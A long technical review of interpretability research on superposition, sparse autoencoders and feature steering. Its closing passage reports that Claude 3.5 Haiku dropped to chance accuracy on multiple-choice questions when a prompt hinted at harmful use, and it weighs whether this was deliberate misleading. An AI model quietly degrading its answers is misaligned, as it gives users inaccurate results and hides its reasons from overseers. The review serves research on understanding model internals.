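"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons in the middle layers that each seemed to have one meaning, such as French text or code in the Go language. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised its loss on French by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, the increase was 0.2 per cent. The toy models also gave the most important features their own dimensions, so under the hypothesis we would expect a mixture of shared and dedicated neurons.

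It is very difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have thought it was one of the model's clearest cases of a neuron with a single meaning.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a property can require several neurons without superposition. A model might represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe would need all three, but each would have a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition. Composition does not explain the word pairs well, because their neurons respond to so many unrelated phrases. But a probe shows only that the sum of three neurons is available to later layers, and the team did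 not show that any of those layers uses it. Cammarata raised the same objection to the car feature supposedly hidden among dog neurons in InceptionV1.

### Scaling laws and the width of the stream

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that superposition helps explain this. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features are much more common than others. They controlled how many features the model stored by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights.

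With little superposition, a model of width $m$ stores roughly its $m$ most common features, and its loss depends on how often the others occur. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha - 1}$. With strong superposition, the model stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps between them. The squared overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/m$, and so does the loss, unless the frequencies are very unequal.

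These predictions are far apart for language, where token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. Without much superposition, the exponent $\alpha - 1$ would be near zero and extra width would hardly help. With strong superposition, doubling the width should halve this part of the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

to four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, where $L_0$ is the loss that does not depend on size. They found $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied a value of 0.88.

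The study also measured overlaps directly, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and taking its direction from the matrix that produces the logits. Some overlap is inevitable here. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. For $n$ vectors of length one in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be lower than

$$\frac{n - m}{m(n - 1)},$$

which is 0.00128 in this case. For random directions it would be $1/m$, or 0.00130. Liu and colleagues found that the average in real models was roughly $1/m$, but this is what one would see whether training had arranged the directions carefully or not at all.

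The fit to the loss is better evidence, though other theories also predict a loss inversely proportional to width. In one of them, the loss falls because noise averages out across many parameters with the same function. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues had no precise theory of what depth contributes. Their results make strong superposition of tokens at the model's output plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about the abstract features that interest circuit researchers.

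### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors proposed in November 2026 that both camps are partly right, because transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models near their full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features. Yıldırım (2026) argues in *Superposition Is Not Necessary* that a transformer for forecasting time series doesn't need superposition, so whether a transformer needs it may also depend on the kind of data.

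One of her four reasons is that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 12 MLP layers have 36,864 neurons, which all write to a stream of 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the stream would have to carry 48 neuron directions for each of its dimensions, unless many neurons wrote the same things. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes the related point that even a perfect set of features has to communicate through the narrow residual stream.

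Two more of her reasons concern noise. Drawing on her work with toy models, she argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. In the absolute-value network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, a second neuron had to cancel the first one's mistakes. Neurons that correct errors are not free to compute anything new. The noise matters less when features are rarely active together. The construction by Hänni and colleagues shows that a layer can compute with very sparse features despite the noise, but the experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim produced such a solution only with an unusual loss. This objection mostly doesn't apply to word pairs, because they are mutually exclusive.

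Her remaining reason is that VPD, the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, used fewer MLP subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons. This count is relevant but hard to interpret, because VPD's training rewards using few subcomponents and because many features can pass through each one.

She also considers the obvious objection that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to build an MLP that stores a list of facts without any training. To store $F$ facts, the MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$. This is the best possible rate, and earlier studies had found that trained language models come close to it. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but about 4.7 million weights. If the constant of proportionality were 1 (with logarithms to base 2), those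 weights could hold about 260,000 facts, or 85 per neuron.

Neurons must therefore share facts, but they can do so without superposition. There are nearly 5 billion ways to choose three neurons out of 3,072, so a layer could identify a huge number of facts by combining neurons that each have a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts depend on many neurons with related meanings fits this account.

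Another of Shone and Dunlap's results is more direct evidence about the neurons. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it serves several unrelated features, as in the absolute-value network, it should affect the outputs for all of them whenever it is active. They rarely found two unrelated concepts in one neuron's output, which is evidence against heavy superposition in the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons. However, interference spread thinly over hundreds of concepts might not look like a second concept. Tigges and colleagues' finding that most neurons have one dominant function is also evidence against heavy superposition.

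The case for superposition is strong in the residual stream, where superposition follows almost directly from comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. For MLP neurons, the case is strongest for word pairs in the early layers of fairly small models from 2023, and much weaker elsewhere.

### Features that need more than one dimension

All of this treats a feature as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether some features need several dimensions. Any two features span a plane together, so they needed a test that distinguishes a true two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if someone can rotate and shift its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

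- **Separable**: the parts are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. A place's latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **Mixture**: on some inputs the points lie in a space of fewer dimensions, such as a line, and on the rest they lie elsewhere. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, would be an example.

A continuous circle meets neither condition. However it is rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real data are never this exact, so Engels and colleagues used two scores instead of a strict test. One is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share across all rotations. The other is the largest fraction of points that fits in a thin band around a line.

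Researchers looked for multidimensional features by grouping SAE directions that pointed in similar directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many separate directions, because describing each point with two coordinates would keep two units active on every input and incur a higher sparsity penalty. It can therefore be hard to tell from a list of learned features that some of them belong together.

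Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B seemed to use their circles in calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. On the basis of interventions in both models, Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles were the basic units of computation in these tasks. They proposed a revised hypothesis,

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

in which each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with one or more dimensions and the matrix $V_i$ places it in the activation space. Different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, and there are still many more of them than dimensions.

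Curves can also represent quantities. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Each learned feature covers a stretch of this curve, and attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the line width.

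### Seven days or a continuous ring

If the weekdays form a continuous circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late hour shifted a day's position towards the day before or after. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined these in-between points, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When the activation was moved around the ring in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The later layers were less sensitive to small changes in seven regions, one for each day, which stretched outwards like spokes.

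They then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the ring. Times of day shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring. Moving a day along the ring barely changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train, whereas an equally large change in the direction that encoded time shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps, and neither did ordinary text.

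Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the weekday ring is more like the pentagon than a new kind of object. Seven features that never occur together can share a plane. If their directions have length one and are evenly spaced, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.62. With a bias of −0.62 and a ReLU, the day that is present has a reading of 0.38 and the other six have zero. This is the original kind of superposition, in which seven one-dimensional features share two dimensions. The toy model cannot explain why the days are in calendar order, since any other order would interfere just as little.

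### When overlap helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) attribute such ordering to correlations in the data. Suppose two words always occur together and share a single dimension, each with a direction of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. When both are present, each word has the correct reading of 1, with ½ from its own direction and ½ from the other's. The overlap would cause errors only if one word appeared without the other, because both readings would then be ½.

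To study this with realistic correlations, they trained the toy model on text from Wikipedia. Each example recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a block of 20 lines. "January" appears with "December" and "February" more often than with "August", and the learned directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", so seeing "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". No two months' directions were at right angles, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovered 98 per cent of the months' variance. In the original toy models, by contrast, features that occurred together tended to be at right angles.

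Helpful and harmful overlap can coexist. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but other words from the same passage improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the examples containing it. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

Whether helpful overlap between features dominates depends on how many dimensions the model has. In an experiment with 12 features that had circular correlations, the model arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it switched to the opposed pairs that Elhage and colleagues had described. Weight decay also favours helpful overlap, because overlapping features in this way needs shorter vectors.

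Prieto and colleagues point out that circles can have another cause. They trained a small network to give the direction from one city to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities like a map, because the task required their coordinates. A circle or a map alone therefore doesn't show why a model has that geometry. Claude has to compare character counts with another quantity, so its curve may be closer to the map of cities than to the months.

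The main model contains no transformer layers and reconstructs sets of words instead of predicting text. It shows that correlated data can produce the ordered circles seen in language models, but it doesn't show that those circles arose this way.

### Whether the hypothesis survives

These findings amend the hypothesis more than they replace it. Engels and colleagues kept the claim that models have more features than dimensions, but allowed some features to have several dimensions. Prieto and colleagues also kept the claim that features overlap, but showed that overlap is not always harmful. The simple geometry, in which unrelated directions spread out as far as possible, does not hold, so a researcher who finds a small connection between two overlapping features cannot assume that it is noise.

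*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the deeper assumption that directions correspond to the concepts a model uses. If they do, lengthening a vector should make its concept stronger, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four lengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

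Hewitt found these vectors by searching for ones with strange effects, and the model may never produce anything like them itself. The results are a good reason not to trust a direction merely because adding it changes the output, but they do not show that the features a model forms on ordinary text behave the same way. If those features do, a list of directions would be a poor starting point for any circuit.

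### Counting features without a dictionary

Most of the disagreement would disappear if someone could count a model's features. The size of an SAE's dictionary doesn't give this count, because the researcher chooses it. Shi and colleagues define a suitable quantity, the packing degree, as the number of features that one decoder can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. The packing degree depends on the decoder. For example, if two rare features share one dimension in opposite directions, it is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder if the required accuracy is high.

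The definition also assumes that the features are known. To apply it to a real model, one could list many properties in advance, label a large body of text for them, and count how many a single decoder can recover from one layer. The properties would have to be reasonably independent, since "mentions Paris" and "mentions the capital of France" should not count twice. Even a random network makes many combinations of its inputs readable, so each property would also need an intervention showing that changing its value changes the model's behaviour.

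Gupta and colleagues' sensitivity maps suggest a way to count the states a model distinguishes without starting from a list. Later layers responded in nearly the same way to all the activations around a given weekday, so the number of such regions was the number of states. They could find these regions because they already knew which plane to search, and nobody has a comparable method for all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream.

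The narrower dispute about neurons should be easier to settle. Researchers could take the neurons that jointly identify a word pair in a large current model and look for a later neuron or attention head that depends on their combined output. If they found many such neurons or heads, Linsefors's claim would be wrong for the early layers. If repeated careful searches found none, the best evidence for superposition in MLP neurons would have the same weakness that Cammarata sees in the hidden car.

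## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features?

An SAE produces a dictionary from any activations, including those of an untrained network. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from weakest to strongest, starting with the claim that it is present in the activations and ending with the claim that it explains the network's computation. Good reconstruction and clear descriptions support only the weaker claims. To test the stronger ones, researchers have looked for results that would differ between a dictionary of the model's own features and an arbitrary dictionary.

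### Dictionaries for random networks and random dictionaries

One such comparison uses transformers with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were close for random and trained networks. Both were far above a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained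 from random one-layer models.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. Let $z$ be a sparse list of properties of the text, and let the input be $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the properties' directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is still a sparse sum, only with different directions. An SAE can find those directions even if $W$ is random. A unit that responds to the single token "lion" is easy to describe and needs no learning on the network's part. Heap and colleagues showed in toy models that random layers with nonlinear functions may even make their input look sparser, but they did not establish which effect explains the results for transformers.

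Another measure did separate the two kinds of network. In trained models, the strongest activations of a typical SAE feature were spread over more distinct tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed concentrated on one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs miss what a trained model has learned. Supporters of SAEs can reasonably reply that the experiment discredits a score, not the dictionaries, but they are still left without much evidence that the many features responding to a single token reflect anything the model learned.

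Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 units. They froze the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives results for one type of SAE with about 160 active units per token. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one learned feature (guessing would give 0.5). The editing score measures whether changing learned features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

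| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of learned features were also nearly as accurate when the decoder was kept near its initial values (0.88) as with full training (0.90). The probing result is easy to explain because some of the 73,728 units will match almost any concept by chance.

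Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. In 30 comparisons across two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines did equally well.

The directions in the third version are also not entirely random. A direction of length one can consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. It can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the possible similarity fell to 0.31, but the editing score was still 0.68. So the objection weakens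 the result but doesn't overturn it. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method.

### The same data with a different random start

If SAEs recover the model's own features, two runs on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 units each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the units one to one across the two SAEs to maximise the average similarity. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

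Only 42 per cent of the units were shared, compared with 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the units in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any other run. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available match in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

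Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 5 per cent. These figures are more favourable than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

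Removing unstable features also did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose this ratio because unstable features were active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings more often (39 per cent against 11 per cent), while descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles.

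The unstable features changed from run to run, but the subspace they occupied stayed largely the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features generic directions and put another 20 in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the units they found for the other 20 reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time. A plane has two dimensions, so many sets of directions can describe the points in it about equally well, and the random start determines which set an SAE finds. SAE features for the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found should be unstable for the same reason, and the plane may be a better unit there than any direction in it. The artificial example shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

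The same measure distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had good descriptions. Recurrence is therefore a better test of whether features are the model's own than description scores are.

Researchers can also make dictionaries more stable:

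- With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 81 per cent of features were stable and only 0.3 per cent unstable. But this type of SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at almost the same sparsity.
- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that returned most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.
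- More training helps up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

SAEs learn to reconstruct activations well long before their features become stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was only slightly worse than the reference's, but just 2 per cent of the features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match. After 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Weakly matched features could have unrelated meanings. For example, one responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

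Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the dictionary an SAE learns from a sample of the data approaches the full-data dictionary as the sample grows, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. If the best solutions contain different features, more data will not fix this. Even a feature that recurs across training runs may not belong to the model, because all the runs share a training objective. If this objective favours a distorted description, the distortion will recur too.

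### The missing natural size

The best-known distortion is feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one, as the base64 feature did in Bricken and colleagues' work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that splitting does not end in a complete list of indivisible features, which would have made it harmless. By moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, they found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of a large SAE, treating each direction as a data point. Many of these directions were combinations of features from a smaller SAE, so many of the larger dictionary's features could be divided further.

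A small dictionary causes its own problem, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) points out. If an SAE has fewer units than there are true features, and the features are correlated, it mixes them. Suppose an SAE has a unit for beaches but none for the sea, and the sea appears in half of the passages about beaches and almost nowhere else. Let $b$ and $s$ be the directions for beaches and the sea, and suppose they are orthogonal unit vectors. If the unit uses $b$ alone, the squared error is 0 when the sea is absent and 1 when it is present, so it averages ½. If the unit uses $b + \tfrac{1}{2}s$, the error is ¼ in both cases. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower when the SAE mixes half of the sea direction into the beach feature.

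Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find basic units or choose a dictionary size that suits their task. Choosing a size by task is sensible for someone who wants a useful tool, but it means giving up the claim that there is one right list of features. A circuit drawn with such features may also change with the size of the dictionary.

The problem may go deeper than size. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, imagines a model with 1,000 animal features that all lie in a space of 50 attributes, such as furriness and size. The direction for "elephant" is a weighted sum of attribute directions. Some circuits read the animals, for example to recall facts about elephants, while others read the attributes, for example to predict that someone with allergies will react to a furry animal. Both sets of features can describe the same activation $a$:

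$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j.$$

Here $f_i$ and $c_i$ are the animals' directions and values, and $f'_j$ and $c'_j$ are those of the attributes. A dictionary cannot contain both sets with their correct values, because they would add up to $2a$. Halving all the values would fix the total, but a circuit that reads only "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the 50 attributes. If the dictionary contains only the animals, every circuit that reads size has up to 1,000 small connections.

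In the discussion of this example, a commenter objected that the attributes are the real units, since an elephant in this scheme cannot vary independently of its attributes. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is still special because circuits read it, and that a graph made only of attributes would not show those circuits. If he is right, researchers should first find the circuits and then see which directions those circuits read. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to do this. The example shows that a model could have features without a dictionary of them. Bushnaq suspects that such cases are common, but nobody has measured their frequency.

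### How a general feature acquires exceptions

Another distortion is absorption, where a narrow feature takes over from a general one. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Let $g$ be the model's direction for "starts with L" and $s$ its direction for whatever is specific to lions, both of length one and at right angles. If we ignore everything else, "lake" produces the activation $g$ and "lion" produces $g + s$. An accurate dictionary has the entries $g$ and $s$. On "lion", both are active with value 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$.

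Now replace the second entry with $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. On "lion", this entry alone gives a perfect reconstruction with the value $\sqrt{2}$:

$$g + s = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{g + s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41, and one unit is active instead of two. "Lake" still activates the first entry. A TopK SAE also benefits, because it can use the spare unit for something else.

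The SAE's simple encoder can produce this pattern. The first unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((g - s) \cdot x)$, which is 1 for "lake" and 0 for "lion". The second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\, s \cdot x)$, which is 0 for "lake" and $\sqrt{2}$ for "lion". The reconstruction stays perfect because the word "lion" always starts with L, so the second entry never adds $g$ to an input that lacks it.

The model in this example has a general variable for the first letter, and it is active on "lion", but the dictionary does not show this. Someone who read only the first unit's strongest examples would label it "starts with L" and have no reason to expect the exception. An attribution graph for a question about the first letter of "lion" could show a direct connection from the lion feature to the answer, as if the model had memorised the fact separately. Absorption might also explain why Bricken and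 colleagues' Arabic feature missed the prefix "al-", though they did not test for it.

More data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. Matryoshka SAEs address the cause more directly by using nested dictionaries, the smallest of which may have room for "starts with L" but not for "lion". But when Korznikov and colleagues tested them on other artificial data, these SAEs recovered some medium-frequency features instead of a few of the most common ones.

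### Measuring what the dictionary leaves out

Even a stable dictionary without absorption would be incomplete if it left out part of the activations. For TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) fitted the reconstruction error with the formula

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used for the SAE as a fraction of what GPT-4's own training took. The error is on a normalised scale. The second term shrinks very slowly, since halving it takes nearly 4,000 times as much computing power. The constant 0.09 would remain however much one spent. This is an extrapolation, and it does not reveal whether the remainder is noise, very rare features or something that a sparse sum of directions cannot express.

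The size of the error also doesn't show how much it matters to the model, so researchers substitute the reconstruction for the original activations and measure the loss. Many papers report the result as "loss recovered":

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

The fraction of loss an SAE recovers is $(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}})/(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}})$, where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when researchers set the activations to zero. Bushnaq considers this measure misleading, and a commenter on his post gave an example. If $L_{\text{model}}$ is 2, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is 3 and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is 13, the SAE has recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91 per cent, even though an increase from 2 to 3 would make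 a language model much worse. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model almost destroys it, so an SAE can easily do much better than zeroing.

Bushnaq proposes instead to estimate, from published scaling laws, how much training compute a model would need to reach $L_{\text{SAE}}$, and to divide that by the compute used to train the original. This measure reflects how much harder a given improvement in loss becomes as models get better. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is a far greater drop in ability than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The best result he knew of was the 10 per cent for GPT-4, and he guessed that most SAEs would score between 1 and 10 per cent or worse. These figures are for an SAE at one layer, but a circuit study usually needs several at once, which may degrade the model further.

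Other researchers in the discussion agreed with the criticism of loss recovered but said a suitable scaling curve is often hard to find. One expected SAEs to be useful despite a large drop in equivalent compute. Equivalent compute also can't be used alone, because, as Bushnaq noted, the model's own neurons reconstruct a layer perfectly without explaining anything. Still, it is the most informative of these numbers about completeness. A dictionary that reduces GPT-4 to a model with a tenth of its training has missed or distorted much of what GPT-4 learned from the other nine tenths.

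Training SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as its activations lowers the model's loss when SAE reconstructions replace those activations. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses the SAE's features to compute that output.

### Testing on models with known features

With artificial activations, researchers can choose the true features and compare an SAE's learned dictionary with them. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of units and sparsity.

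When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types of SAE recovered almost none (one recovered only 3 of the 3,200), yet they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

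This is clear evidence that a decent reconstruction can come from the wrong dictionary. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the artificial features were unusually crowded. Sparse recovery of $K$ active features out of $N$ needs roughly $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions. For the artificial data, with 20 active features out of 3,200, that is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions it had. For 160 active features out of 73,728 it is about 980, well below Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. However, real features are correlated, which should make them harder to separate. TopK's advantage also disappeared on Gemma-2-2B, where its randomised versions again came close to the trained one.

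Researchers who construct artificial activations also assume that the superposition hypothesis is true, so these activations cannot test whether a network's features are sparse directions. To test that, researchers need trained networks with variables they can check, such as networks trained on board games, where the position of every piece is known after each move. Heap and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. But a property that a person can name, such as a knight on a certain square, may not be the variable the model uses. Researchers would also have to change the learned feature and check that the model's moves change as they would if the knight were elsewhere.

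The transformers that OpenAI trained with mostly zero weights could provide another test, since researchers already know what some of their neurons do. SAEs aren't built to favor individual neurons, so if SAEs with different random starts and dictionary sizes all returned the same known variables, without exceptions like "lion", that would be good evidence that the method can find what a network uses. These models are an easy case, though, because they have little need for superposition. If SAEs failed even on them, researchers would have little reason to trust a dictionary of millions of features from a model whose features nobody can check.

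## Do features control behaviour, and do they beat simpler methods?

If learned features are units of computation, changing one should change the model's behaviour in the way its description predicts. Researchers test this with ablation, which removes an active feature, and steering, which pushes the activations along a feature's direction. Shi and colleagues require such an intervention for the stronger claims in their ranking. But an intervention can work for the wrong reason, and methods that need no dictionary often change behaviour more effectively.

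### What ablation and steering can prove

Suppose a later layer detects a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector $h$ with a direction $u$ of length one. A researcher doesn't know $u$ but has a candidate direction $v$, also of length one. Steering along $v$ and removing $v$ give

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Let $h$ be $5u$ when the concept is present, and let $u \cdot v$ be 0.1, so the candidate is almost at right angles to the correct direction. With $\alpha = 50$, steering raises the later layer's reading by 5, and the model behaves as if the concept were there. Ablating $v$ when the concept really is present only lowers the reading from 5 to 4.95.

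Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model normally represents anything along it. The vectors that Hewitt trained to have strange effects are an extreme case. Needing to steer strongly is a warning sign. In the example above, the added vector had to be ten times the size of the natural signal.

Keeping an edit within its natural range doesn't remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the reason in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Let $a$ be a direction that tracks the concept but that no later layer reads. Let $b$ be a direction that later layers do read but that stays at zero on ordinary text. Both have length one and they are at right angles. The researcher's candidate is $v = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$. One prompt produces the activation $a$ and another produces $-a$. If the researcher replaces the second prompt's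 component along $v$ with the first prompt's, the result is

$$-a + \sqrt{2}\,v = -a + (a + b) = b.$$

Later layers now read $b$, which changes the output. The inserted value occurs naturally along $v$, but the model never uses $b$ on ordinary text, so its real mechanism must be somewhere else.

Ablation can understate a feature's importance, because other parts of the model may compensate for whatever is removed, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. It can also overstate it, because removing something can damage the model just by producing activations unlike any in training. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular role. An edit that restores a lost ability is much stronger evidence, because random damage rarely improves a model.

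### A refusal feature that spoils multiple-choice answers

In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported an edit of that kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku first answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model had lost its preference for the right answer. A deliberate plan to mislead the user might instead have made it pick the wrong answer consistently.

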